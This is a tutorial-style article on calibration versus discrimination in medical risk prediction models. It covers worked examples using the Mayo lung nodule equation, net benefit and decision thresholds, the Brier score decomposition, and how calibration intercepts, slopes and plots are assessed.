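# Calibration and discrimination in risk prediction, and updating a model's intercept

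## Ranking people by risk and stating the risk correctly

A risk model uses a person's characteristics to estimate the probability that an event occurs. The event may be in the future, such as a heart attack within ten years, or it may be an undiagnosed disease that the person already has. Doctors use these probabilities to decide whom to operate on, test further or leave alone, and patients use them to make their own decisions. Medical statisticians have written most of the literature on how such models fail.

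A model has good discrimination if it mostly gives higher risks to people who have the event than to people who do not. It has good calibration if the risks it states match how often the event happens, so that about 20 in 100 of the people given a 20% risk have the event. A model can have either property without the other, and researchers check discrimination far more often. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite several systematic reviews that found this imbalance. They consider it a problem because unreliable risks can mislead even when the model ranks people well.

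### From characteristics to a probability

Many medical risk models come from logistic regression, a method that adds up a person's characteristics, each with its own weight, and converts the sum into a probability. A long-serving example estimates the chance that a single nodule in the lung is cancer. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic built it on 419 patients from the mid-1980s. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in modelling the risk of benign and malignant lung nodules*, reproduce the equation:

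log-odds = −6.8272 + 0.0391 × age + 0.7917 × smoker + 1.3388 × earlier cancer + 0.1274 × diameter in mm + 1.0407 × spiky edge + 0.7838 × upper lobe

Age and diameter enter the model as numbers. The other four characteristics count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The six weights are the model's coefficients, and the constant, −6.8272, is its intercept, which sets the general level of all the risks. No real patient has a log-odds of −6.8272, because that would require an age and a nodule diameter of zero.

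The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not occur, p/(1 − p). A risk of 20% means odds of 0.25, and a risk of 50% means odds of 1. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at a risk of 50%, negative at smaller risks and positive at larger ones. Terms can be added freely on this scale because any sum converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. A patient's sum is also called the linear predictor.

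For a 60-year-old smoker with no earlier cancer and a smooth 15 mm nodule in an upper lobe, age contributes 2.346, smoking 0.792, diameter 1.911 and the upper lobe 0.784. Adding these to the intercept gives −0.995. Raising e (about 2.718) to that power gives odds of 0.37. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds (0.37/1.37) gives the model's estimate of this patient's risk of cancer, 27%.

Adding 1 to the intercept and changing nothing else raises every patient's log-odds by 1, but it raises their probabilities by different amounts.

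| Patient | Log-odds | Risk | Log-odds after adding 1 | Risk after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 40, never smoked, smooth 8 mm nodule, lower lobe | −4.24 | 1.4% | −3.24 | 3.8% |
| Age 60, smoker, smooth 15 mm nodule, upper lobe | −0.99 | 27% | 0.01 | 50% |
| Age 75, smoker, earlier cancer, spiky 25 mm nodule, upper lobe | 3.25 | 96% | 4.25 | 99% |

The middle patient's predicted risk rises by 23 percentage points, and the other two patients' risks rise by two or three. The ranking stays the same because adding the same constant to every sum cannot change their order.

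The level of risk still matters to the patients because it guides their treatment. *The Value of a Seven-Autoantibody Panel Combined with the Mayo Model* lists the American College of Chest Physicians' cut-offs: watchful waiting below 5%, a needle biopsy between 5% and 65%, and surgery above 65%. If the intercept were too high by 2, the 60-year-old's risk would come out at 73%, which points to surgery instead of a biopsy. The 40-year-old's would come out at nearly 10%, which points to a needle biopsy instead of watchful waiting.

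### Checking both properties on six people

Suppose six people have a lung nodule and two of them turn out to have cancer. The event rate, the share of a population in which the event occurs, is then 33%. Medical papers also call it prevalence or incidence. The table shows each person's outcome and the risk each of three models predicted.

| Person | Cancer? | Model's risk | Every risk doubled | Event rate for everyone |
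|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 45% | 90% | 33% |
| 2 | no | 45% | 90% | 33% |
| 3 | yes | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| 4 | no | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| 5 | no | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 6 | no | 10% | 20% | 33% |

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), also called the c-statistic. It is the probability that a random person with the event got a higher predicted risk than a random person without it. Pairing each person who has cancer with each person who does not gives eight pairs here. Person 1 has a higher risk than persons 4, 5 and 6 and ties with person 2, which counts as half, for a total of 3.5. Person 3 has a higher risk than persons 4, 5 and 6 but a lower risk than person 2, which adds 3. The AUC is therefore 6.5/8, or 0.81. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. The curve in the name plots the share of people with the event whom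 the model flags against the share of people without it whom the model flags, over all possible cut-offs. The Mayo model had an AUC of 0.80 on 210 patients whom its developers had set aside when building it.

The model is calibrated on average. The six risks in its column sum to 200%, so it predicts two cancers, and two occur. Agreement between the average predicted risk and the event rate is called calibration-in-the-large, and it is the weakest form of calibration. Full calibration requires agreement at each level of risk, which takes hundreds of people to check properly. Here, only person 3 has a risk of 40%, and one person's outcome can't show whether 40% of people at that risk have cancer.

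Doubling every risk ruins the calibration, because the model now predicts four cancers where there are two. The AUC is still 0.81, because every pair stays in the same order. If persons 1 and 2 had been the ones with cancer, the ranking would have been perfect, with an AUC of 1, and doubling the risks would not have changed that either. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give an extreme example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all of its risks were divided by 100, a woman who almost certainly has cancer would get a risk low enough to count against advanced surgery, but the AUC would stay the same. They found a milder form of this problem when they tested ADNEX on 894 women. The AUC was 0.91, but 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted.

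Ratios between people's predicted risks can mislead in the same way. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* describes a high-risk and a low-risk patient with predicted risks of 7% and 1%, whose real risks are 70% and 10%. The model correctly predicts that the first patient is seven times as likely to have the event as the second, but it greatly underestimates both risks.

The model in the last column of the table has the opposite problem. It gives everyone a risk of 33%, so the average is exactly right, but all eight pairs are ties and the AUC is 0.5. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues use this model in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* to argue that calibration-in-the-large cannot be the only test. The model also meets the full definition of calibration, since a third of the people it assigns 33% do have cancer. One might fall back on the event rate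 when there is no information about the patient, according to the documentation of CalibrationCurves, a software package for checking risk models. But it doesn't help a doctor decide which of the six people to biopsy.

### Why risks go wrong when a model moves

A logistic model fitted in the standard way is calibrated on average for the patients used to build it, because fitting sets the intercept so that the predicted number of events matches the actual number. It may be miscalibrated for other patients.

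The most obvious cause is a different event rate. According to Du and colleagues, 23% of the lung nodules in the Mayo data were malignant, against 54% in a group of American veterans and about 5% in a Canadian screening programme. A higher event rate does not in itself make the predictions wrong. If the new patients are older and have larger nodules, the model's coefficients raise their log-odds, and their predicted risks rise too. Errors come from the part of the difference that the model's predictors do not explain, for instance an exposure that it leaves out or a referral system that sends the worrying cases to one hospital. You therefore cannot tell from the event rates alone which way a model will err. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that overestimated risk in Innsbruck, even though 44% of patients there had the disease, against 31% of the patients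 used to develop the model.

Whether a change in the mix of patients upsets calibration may depend on the direction of causation between predictors and outcome. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, separates diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms used as predictors, from prognosis, where characteristics such as age and cholesterol help cause the event. In the diagnostic part of a simulation, a test value averages 1 in the sick and 0 in the healthy, with the same spread in both. A value of 0.5 is equally common in the two groups, so a person with that value has a risk equal to the event rate: 20% in a screening programme where 20% are sick, and 50% in a hospital where half are. On the log-odds scale, the risk at every test value is 1.39 higher in the hospital. The AUC is about 0.76 in both places, because the test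 values of the sick and of the healthy are distributed the same way in each. A model from the screening programme would therefore rank hospital patients as well as it ranks screening patients, but underestimate all their risks.

For prognostic models, by contrast, a change in patient mix should shift the AUC and leave calibration intact. If the new hospital merely has older patients, a given patient's risk is the same as before. This reasoning is sound as long as only the mix changes, but real moves often change more than that. The evidence is also lopsided, since only 16 of the 1,170 published validations of heart-disease models that van Amsterdam examined concerned diagnostic models. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes prognostic models for kidney injury acquired in hospital. Researchers built the models on American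 veterans admitted in 2003 and tracked them until 2012. By van Amsterdam's account, a change in mix alone should have preserved their calibration. Instead, the AUC stayed near 0.75 and the models increasingly overestimated risk as the event rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Something outside the predictors had probably changed, perhaps the care itself.

Differences in measurement can also spoil calibration. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated applying models to the same population again, changing only how a predictor was measured, and that alone was enough to spoil the calibration. They distinguish a constant error, as when a clinic switches to a glucose monitor that reads a little high, from one that grows with the true value, as when heavier people understate their weight by more. In the Mayo equation, measuring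 every nodule 2 mm too large raises every log-odds by 0.25, which is the same as raising the intercept by 0.25. Measuring every nodule 20% too large raises the log-odds by 0.25 for a patient with a 10 mm nodule and by 0.64 for a patient with a 25 mm nodule, so no single change to the intercept can correct both. A model fitted to less accurate readings can also perform worse on more accurate ones.

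Overfitting is a flaw in the model from the start, and it shows up when the model is used on new patients. With few patients and many candidate predictors, fitting builds chance patterns in the sample into the model as if they were real. Van Calster and colleagues showed this with simulated patients whose true risks they knew. They fitted a model with the right four predictors in the right form to only 100 patients, 56 of whom had the event. On 10,000 new patients, its high risks were too high and its low risks too low, and its risks were somewhat too high on average. When they fitted the model to 10,000 patients instead, the problem largely disappeared. Unlike a missing exposure or a monitor that reads high, overfitting mostly spreads the risks too far apart, which the calibration slope measures, and it also tends to lower the AUC.

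Some of these faults shift everyone's log-odds by the same amount. Re-estimating only the intercept on local patients, a procedure called recalibration-in-the-large, can correct such a shift. It is easy to do and does not change how the model ranks people. Whether it is worth doing depends on when a wrong level of risk does more damage than imperfect ranking, and on how much of that damage a new intercept can repair, since the fault in a real model is seldom a pure shift.

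## Why correct risks matter for decisions: the mathematical argument

Doubling every risk left the AUC for the six people with lung nodules unchanged, as would any change that keeps people in the same order. Suppose we replace every predicted risk p with g(p), where g gives a larger output whenever its input is larger. For two people with predicted risks p and q, g(p) exceeds g(q) exactly when p exceeds q, and g(p) equals g(q) exactly when p equals q. Every pair therefore counts toward the AUC as it did before, so the AUC does not change.

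An error in the level of the risks, however large, therefore does not change the AUC, and correcting the level cannot raise it. Whether the error matters depends on how people use the risks. A clinic choosing 50 of 500 applicants for a programme only needs to rank them by risk. But a doctor deciding whether a patient should have a biopsy compares that patient's risk with a cut-off, so an incorrect risk can lead to the wrong decision.

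### Where the decision threshold comes from

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive the cut-off from two quantities. P is the profit from treating a person who has the disease, compared with not treating that person. L is the loss from treating a person who does not have it. Someone with risk p has a chance p of gaining P and a chance 1 − p of losing L, so treatment is worthwhile on average if

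p × P > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p/(1 − p) > L/P.

The decision threshold t is the risk at which the two sides balance:

t/(1 − t) = L/P, or t = L/(L + P).

The odds of the threshold equal the harm of a false positive (treating someone without the disease) divided by the benefit of a true positive (treating someone with it). A threshold of 20% has odds of 1 to 4, so using it implies that the benefit of one true positive equals the harm of four false positives. Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, describe this threshold as being willing to do at most five biopsies to find one cancer.

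Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, derive the same formula from the values of the four possible outcomes. In an example with figures borrowed for colorectal cancer, not treating a healthy person counts as 0 and missing a cancer as −100. An unnecessary procedure counts as −1 because of the risk of bleeding or perforation, and a cancer found early as −11, since the patient bears the same risk and may still die. The profit from treating a person with cancer is then 100 − 11 = 89 and the loss from treating a healthy one is 1, so the threshold is 1/90, or about 1.1%.

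People weigh these outcomes differently, so one model may have to work at many thresholds. Doctors often use a 10% threshold with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Van Calster and colleagues asked clinicians in several countries, and their answers suggested thresholds from 5%, which means accepting 19 unnecessary operations for each useful one, to 40%, which means three unnecessary for every two useful.

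Although the derivation does not involve the model, some researchers choose the cut-off that maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of people with the event whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of people without the event whom it does not flag). Rousson and Zumbrunn tried this on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, an American cohort in which 30% had died of coronary heart disease within 30 years, and got a cut-off of 30.6%. For a doctor whose own threshold was much higher or lower, using this cut-off was worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

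### From the threshold to net benefit

To compare models at a given threshold, one can add up the consequences of using each. If a model flags TP people who have the event and FP people who do not, the total gain is TP × P − FP × L. Dividing by P removes the unit of value, and dividing by the number of people, N, gives the net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t).

Net benefit is the number of true positives per person, minus a deduction for false positives. Rousson and Zumbrunn trace the idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The formula has no separate term for missed cases, but each one lowers net benefit because the number of events is fixed, so a missed case means one fewer true positive. A perfect model has a net benefit equal to the event rate.

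Two policies need no model and serve as benchmarks. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. Treating everyone has a net benefit of π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t), where π is the event rate. This is positive when the threshold t is below the event rate and negative when it is above. A model with a lower net benefit than either policy is called harmful because people would be better off without it.

### Two models for the same thousand people

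Suppose 1,000 people are at risk of an event that will happen to 100 of them, and the decision threshold is 20%. Model A sorts them into two groups and gives each group the right risk. Model B sorts them into three groups and separates high risks from low ones better, but it multiplies everyone's odds by 2.5, which is the same as setting the intercept 0.92 too high on the log-odds scale.

| Group | People | Events | True risk | Predicted risk | Flagged at 20%? |
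|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, high | 200 | 60 | 30% | 30% | yes |
| Model A, low | 800 | 40 | 5% | 5% | no |
| Model B, high | 150 | 60 | 40% | 62.5% | yes |
| Model B, middle | 250 | 25 | 10% | 21.7% | yes |
| Model B, low | 600 | 15 | 2.5% | 6.0% | no |

There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one person with the event and one without. With ties counted as half, Model A orders 65,000 of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.72, and Model B orders 73,125, for an AUC of 0.81. Anyone who compared only the AUCs would choose Model B.

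At the threshold of 20%, net benefit counts each false positive as the loss of a quarter of a true positive. Model A flags 200 people, 60 with the event and 140 without, so its net benefit is (60 − 140/4)/1,000 = 0.025. Model B flags 400 people, 85 with the event and 315 without, for a net benefit of (85 − 315/4)/1,000 = 0.006. Model B ranks people better, but its net benefit is lower because it gives 250 people with a true risk of 10% a predicted risk just above the threshold.

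If Model B gave the correct risks, it would flag only the 150 people in its top group. Its AUC would still be 0.81, but its net benefit would be (60 − 90/4)/1,000 = 0.0375, which is 50% higher than Model A's.

Model B's errors, whatever their size, do harm only when the treatment threshold falls between a group's true risk and its predicted risk, because otherwise the same people get treated as with the correct risks. For the three groups, these ranges are 2.5% to 6.0%, 10% to 21.7%, and 40% to 62.5%. The next table gives the net benefit at four thresholds, multiplied by 1,000 to express it as net true positives per 1,000 people.

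| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Model B with correct risks | Treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 47.8 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 21.7 |
| 20% | 25.0 | 6.3 | 37.5 | −125 |
| 30% | 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 | −286 |
| 50% | 0 | −30.0 | 0 | −800 |

At treatment thresholds of 8% and 30%, Model B does better than Model A despite its wrong risks. At a threshold of 50% it is harmful, because using it means treating 150 people whose risk is 40%, when the treatment is worthwhile only for those with a risk of at least 50%.

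Pairs like this occur in practice. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, describes a comparison of two models for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy. The Sunnybrook model had an AUC of 0.67, against 0.61 for the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial model, but it was somewhat miscalibrated. Van Calster and Vickers discuss the same two models in men referred for biopsy, 40.7% of whom had cancer. The Sunnybrook model underestimated the risk at thresholds below 40.7%, and over part of that range it was worse than biopsying every man. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial model overestimated the risk at thresholds above 40.7%, and over part of that range it was worse than biopsying no one.

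### Why calibrated risks do no harm

A flagged person whose true risk is r adds one true positive with probability r and costs t/(1 − t) with probability 1 − r. The expected contribution is

r − (1 − r) × t/(1 − t) = (r − t)/(1 − t).

Net benefit is the sum of these contributions over the people flagged, divided by the population size. For Model A, 200 people each contribute (0.30 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.125, or 25 in all. For Model B, the top group contributes 150 × 0.25 = 37.5, and the middle group takes away 250 × 0.125 = 31.25.

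Now suppose that a model is calibrated, so that among the people it gives a risk of r, a share r have the event. It flags people with r at or above t, and none of their contributions can be negative, so the sum is at least 0, the net benefit of treating no one. Treating everyone would add the unflagged people, if there are any. Their risks are below t, so each would make a negative contribution and lower the total. At any threshold, a calibrated model therefore has a net benefit at least as high as that of treating no one or treating everyone.

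Van Calster and colleagues proved this in the paper that set out the hierarchy of calibration. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives a shorter route through the formula

net benefit = (share of people flagged)/(1 − t) × (event rate among the flagged − t).

A model therefore beats treating no one exactly when the event rate among the people it flags is above the threshold. By the same algebra, it beats treating everyone exactly when the event rate among the people it does not flag is below the threshold. At a 20% threshold, 85 of the 400 people Model B flags have the event (21.25%), so the model is only slightly better than treating no one.

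The formula also implies that overestimating risk can be harmful only at thresholds above the event rate, as with Model B at 50%, and that underestimating it can be harmful only at thresholds below the event rate. If a model overestimates every risk, the people it leaves unflagged have true risks below their predicted ones, and so below the threshold. Leaving them untreated is right, so the model is at least as good as treating everyone. When the threshold is below the event rate, treating everyone is better than treating no one, so the model is at least as good as either and cannot be harmful. The same argument in reverse applies to underestimation. Van Calster and Vickers saw this pattern in simulations.

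A correct average risk is not enough for the guarantee to hold, and this is its most important limit for an intercept update. For example, a model could give Model B's three groups risks of 55%, 6.4% and 0.25%. It would predict 82.5 + 16 + 1.5 = 100 events, exactly as many as occur, and rank people just as Model B does. But at a threshold of 50% it would flag the 150 people whose true risk is 40%, and its net benefit would be −0.03. Changing the intercept can't be expected to solve this, because the average is already right and the predicted risks are too far apart. Van Calster and colleagues point out that even a correct intercept and slope together do not rule out harm.

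A calibrated model can also lead to harmful decisions for subgroups. Hoessly gives the example of 50 men and 50 women, a threshold of 50%, and a model that gives everyone a risk of either 80% or 20%. Both figures are right on average. However, the ten men at 80% have a true risk of 40%, so flagging them is worse than treating no men. The ten women at 20% have a true risk of 60%, so leaving them out is worse than treating all the women. The theorem applies to the population as a whole, not to each subgroup. It also concerns expected values, so in a small sample a calibrated model can by chance do worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

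Calibration is sufficient but not necessary to prevent harm. In another of Hoessly's examples, half of the people get a predicted risk of 80% when their true risk is 90%, and the other half get 20% when it is 10%. These predictions are too close to the average, but the model is no worse than treating everyone or no one at any threshold. Between 20% and 80%, it flags only the high-risk half, as the correct risks would. Above 80% it flags no one, and at 20% or below it flags everyone. Because the event rate is 50%, treating no one is better than treating everyone at the high thresholds, and the reverse is true at the low ones. Van Calster and Vickers also found in simulations that a model with this fault lost net benefit but never became harmful.

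### Scores that reward correct risks

Net benefit requires a threshold. When there are many possible thresholds, or no agreed one, researchers can use a single score for the predictions as a whole. The best known is the Brier score, which is lower for better predictions. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

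A score is proper if, on average, no prediction can score better than the true risk. It is strictly proper if every other prediction scores worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and a little algebra proves it. For a person with true risk q and predicted risk p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the prediction, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, Brier remarked that nobody could game the score.

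Accuracy, the share of people classified correctly, lacks this property at most thresholds. With a threshold of 20%, Model B with correct risks classifies 870 of the 1,000 people correctly. A model that gives everyone a risk of zero classifies 900 correctly but misses every event. Accuracy weights missed cases and false alarms equally, which implies a threshold of 50%. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024. More than half of the papers at two of the conferences used accuracy, and few used a proper score.

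Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's risks for their 894 women by re-estimating the model's intercept and slope. Every strictly proper measure improved, but most of the summary measures of classification, including accuracy, got worse. A researcher who relied on those classification measures would have rejected a useful correction. The AUC, which is proper but not strictly proper, did not change.

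The Brier score also shows how much of a model's error a correction could remove. For predictions that fall into groups, let w be a group's share of the population, p its predicted risk, q its event rate and π the overall event rate. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) contains the algebra in full. Summing the expected score over the groups and rearranging gives

Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − π)² + π(1 − π).

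The first term, miscalibration (also called reliability), is zero for a calibrated model. The second, resolution, lowers the score and is large when the groups' event rates are far from the average. The last, uncertainty, depends only on the event rate and equals the score of a model that predicts that rate for everyone.

| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
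| Model A | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.0800 |
| Model B | 0.0118 | 0.0169 | 0.0900 | 0.0849 |
| Model B with correct risks | 0 | 0.0169 | 0.0900 | 0.0731 |

An order-preserving correction keeps the same people grouped together, so it does not change w or q and can change only the first term. Such a correction can lower Model B's score by at most 0.0118 and cannot lower Model A's at all, even though Model A is the weaker model once both are calibrated.

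A low miscalibration term is therefore a poor goal by itself, because some methods achieve it by discarding information. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined an earlier study of neural networks that sort photographs into categories. That study had recommended a version of histogram binning, which divides the predicted probabilities into bands and replaces each prediction with the event rate in its band. Averaged over seven networks on a set of images with 100 categories, miscalibration fell from 0.039 to 0.003 (on a scale multiplied by 100), but resolution fell from 0.702 to 0.128. The Brier score rose from 0.327 to 0.865, and the share of images labelled correctly dropped from 77.5% to 48.3%. Binning had given the same value to predictions that the networks had correctly separated. An intercept update cannot cause this loss in a model that predicts one event, because it never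 creates ties.

For any threshold t, one can define a loss that counts each false positive as t and each missed event as 1 − t. Net benefit is this loss on a different scale. Flores and colleagues explain that the Brier score is proportional to the average of this loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally. Critics object that doctors would never use many of those thresholds, so Flores and colleagues average only over a plausible range. The choice of range can change which model looks better. Over all thresholds, Model A has a lower average loss than Model B, 0.040 against 0.042. Over the range that clinicians gave for ADNEX, 5% to 40%, Model B has the lower average loss, 0.056 against 0.060, because the range leaves out most of the thresholds at which Model B does harm. With correct risks, Model B's average loss over that range would be 0.050.

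### The case for putting discrimination first

A researcher therefore has reason to prefer a model that ranks well even if its risks are wrong, because wrong risks are often easier to fix than poor ranking. Adding a constant to Model B's log-odds makes it the best of the three, but no change to Model A's two predicted risks can raise its net benefit at the 20% threshold above 0.025. Improving Model A would take new predictors or a better use of the old ones. If local data are available for a correction, it makes sense to choose the model by its ranking and then correct it.

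Some decisions depend only on how a model ranks people. Suppose a prevention programme has 150 places and the organisers want to reach as many future cases as possible. Model B's top group has exactly 150 people, 60 of whom will have the event. Model A's high group has 200 people, so the organisers would have to choose 150 of them at random, and about 45 of those would have the event. Model B's risks are inflated, but this makes no difference because only the ranking is used. Flores and colleagues recommend rank-based measures for decisions like this, where the number of places is fixed and treating one person can mean not treating another. They recommend net benefit or a proper score when each person's treatment can be decided independently, which they consider the most common situation.

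Even with a quota, the organisers can't tell from the ranking alone when to stop enrolling people. If the programme had 400 places and its harms justified a threshold of 20%, filling them all would bring in the 250 people whose true risk is 10%, and taking part would do them more harm than good on average. The organisers would do better to leave those places empty.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, defend the AUC on broader grounds. They compared two models on the same data, a naive Bayes model with an AUC of 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.33, and a decision tree with an AUC of 0.67 and a Brier score of 0.24. They calculated each model's average loss over all possible costs of the two errors. When they used the costs to set a threshold for the predicted risks, the decision tree had the lower loss, 0.231 against 0.328. When they used the costs to set the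 share of people to flag, naive Bayes had the lower loss, 0.188 against 0.248, and 0.188 was the lowest of any combination they tried. They concluded that neither measure is right in general. The AUC corresponds to the loss when one flags a chosen share of people, and the Brier score to the loss when one takes the predicted risks at face value.

This is a point in favour of ranking, because choosing a share to flag requires only predictions, not outcomes. But the rule ignores how common the event is. At a threshold of 20%, where missing an event is four times as bad as a false alarm, the rule flags 80% of people. Using Model B on the 1,000 people above, it would flag 800 to find 95 of the 100 events, for a net benefit of −0.081. Choosing the share well would require the local event rate, which is also the main thing required to update an intercept.

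Another solution is to keep the wrong risks and move the cut-off. Model B multiplies the odds by 2.5, so the threshold odds of 0.25 become 0.625, or a predicted risk of 38.5%. Treating people above 38.5% gives the same decisions as the correct risks would at 20%. One could find a suitable cut-off without knowing the factor of 2.5, by trying different values on local patients and keeping the one with the lowest cost. Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX with costs that imply a threshold of 10%. The lowest-cost cut-off was a predicted risk of 6%, as expected from a model whose risks are too low. According to Flores and colleagues, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues showed that choosing the best threshold amounts to recalibrating the model.

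Rothblum and Yona considered how to choose a threshold without local outcomes, when some miscalibration is expected but its direction is unknown. They look for the threshold that minimises the worst possible regret, meaning the gap between the result and what the best threshold would have achieved. Where a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, this means lowering the threshold. At a threshold of 5%, it can be sensible to treat someone with a predicted risk of 4%, because that threshold implies that a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. This approach improved decisions in some realistic cases with data on traumatic brain injury. But for a model like B, whose risks are too high, lowering the threshold would make decisions worse.

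Finding the right cut-off therefore requires outcomes from local patients, just as correcting the risks does. It also has to be repeated for every treatment threshold. With Model B, a doctor who would treat at a true risk of 20% needs a cut-off of 38.5%, one who would treat at 10% needs a cut-off of 21.7%, and patients who weigh the harms for themselves may each need their own. The same data could instead be used to correct the risks once, for all thresholds.

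Moving the cut-off also doesn't help a patient who wants to know their risk. Model B gives 250 people a risk of 22%, but only 10 in 100 of them will have the event. Someone in this group who would accept treatment at a risk of 15% would accept it because of the prediction, and would probably be wrong to. Van Calster and colleagues say the ultimate purpose of improving calibration is to support shared decisions and patient counselling. Even a calibrated model gives a patient only the average risk of everyone with the same prediction, and some of them may belong to groups whose risk is well above or below that average.

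## How calibration is checked: the plot, the intercept and the slope

The model in the previous section that gave its three groups risks of 55%, 6.4% and 0.25% did harm even though it predicted exactly as many events as occurred. Comparing its average predicted risk with the event rate would not have revealed the fault. That requires comparing predicted and observed risks at several levels of risk, and the standard way to do so is a calibration plot.

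### Making the plot

To make a calibration plot, you apply the model to a sample of people whose outcomes you know. You sort them by predicted risk and divide them into groups of equal size, usually five or ten. Each group is one point on the plot, with its average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share who had the event on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal, where predicted and observed risk are equal.

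A plot that groups people by predicted risk depends on where the cuts fall, and one group can contain people with very different predicted risks, whose errors may cancel. A smooth curve avoids the grouping. The usual smoother, loess, estimates the event rate at a predicted risk of, for example, 20% by fitting a small regression to the people with predictions near 20%, with the most weight on the nearest. Repeating this across the range of predicted risks produces the curve. The analyst still has to choose a smoother, and different smoothers give somewhat different curves.

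Every point on the plot is an estimate, so a good plot has confidence bands, usually 1.96 standard errors on either side. In a group of 89 people of whom 20% had the event, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 28%, so a prediction of 25% for that group could be right. A histogram along the bottom shows how many people received each predicted risk. Without it, a reader may give too much weight to a departure from the diagonal at the high end that is based on only four or five people.

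### What the shapes mean

Models B and C show the two basic faults in the 1,000 people from the previous section. Model B multiplies everyone's odds by 2.5. Model C's predictions have the right average but the wrong spread.

| Group | People | Had the event | Model B's risk | Model C's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 40% | 62.5% | 55% |
| Middle | 250 | 10% | 21.7% | 6.4% |
| Low | 600 | 2.5% | 6.0% | 0.25% |

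All of Model B's points lie below the diagonal because its risks are too high everywhere. If they were too low everywhere, the points would all lie above it. Model B makes the same error for everyone on the log-odds scale, but the gap on the plot is 22.5 percentage points in the high group and only 3.5 in the low group. A wrong intercept therefore produces a curve that is farthest from the diagonal near the middle and meets it at 0% and 100%, rather than a line parallel to it.

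Model C's points cross the diagonal. The low and middle groups have more events than the model predicts, and the high group has fewer. The curve is flatter than the diagonal because the predictions are too extreme, which is the typical result of overfitting. Predictions that are too moderate give a curve steeper than the diagonal, as in Hoessly's example in the previous section, where people with predicted risks of 20% and 80% had true risks of 10% and 90%.

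Curves can also bend in ways that neither fault explains. In their paper on the hierarchy of calibration, Van Calster and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a blood marker, and fitted a model that used the raw value. They also fitted a model that left out a strong interaction between two predictors. In both cases the smooth curve departed from the diagonal, even though the average and the overall spread of the risks were exactly right.

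### Four levels of calibration

The same paper sorts the definitions of calibration into four levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What it requires | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (calibration-in-the-large) | The average predicted risk equals the event rate | Observed-to-expected ratio or calibration intercept |
| Weak | The average is right, and the risks are neither too spread out nor too close together | Calibration intercept and calibration slope |
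| Moderate | Among people given any particular risk, that share have the event | Smooth calibration curve |
| Strong | The risk is right for every combination of predictor values | Rarely possible; plots for subgroups come closest |

The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted risks. A ratio above 1 means that the model underestimates risk on average, and a ratio below 1 means that it overestimates risk. If a paper divides expected by observed, the interpretation is reversed. Model B's predicted risks sum to 184, but only 100 events occur, so its ratio is 0.54.

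The intercept and slope come from a logistic regression of the new outcomes on the model's own linear predictor:

log-odds of the event = a + b × linear predictor.

When the regression estimates both numbers, b is the calibration slope. It is 1 if the spread of the predictions is right, below 1 if they are too extreme and above 1 if they are too close together. To get the calibration intercept, the analyst fixes b at 1 and estimates only a. A positive intercept means the predicted risks were too low on average, and a negative one means they were too high.

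| | Ideal | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.92 | 0.00 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Model C shows why the slope has to be fixed when estimating the intercept. If the regression estimates a and b together, a comes out at −0.58, which looks like serious overestimation even though the model's average predicted risk is exactly right. This happens because a is then the log-odds of the event for someone with a predicted risk of 50% (a linear predictor of zero), so it describes only one point on the curve and depends on the slope. With b fixed at 1, a shifts every person's log-odds by the same amount, and it is zero exactly when the predicted and actual numbers of events agree.

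Weak calibration is not a demanding criterion. A logistic model fitted in the standard way has a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1 on its own development data, whatever predictors or other terms it omits, so the intercept and slope are informative only on new patients.

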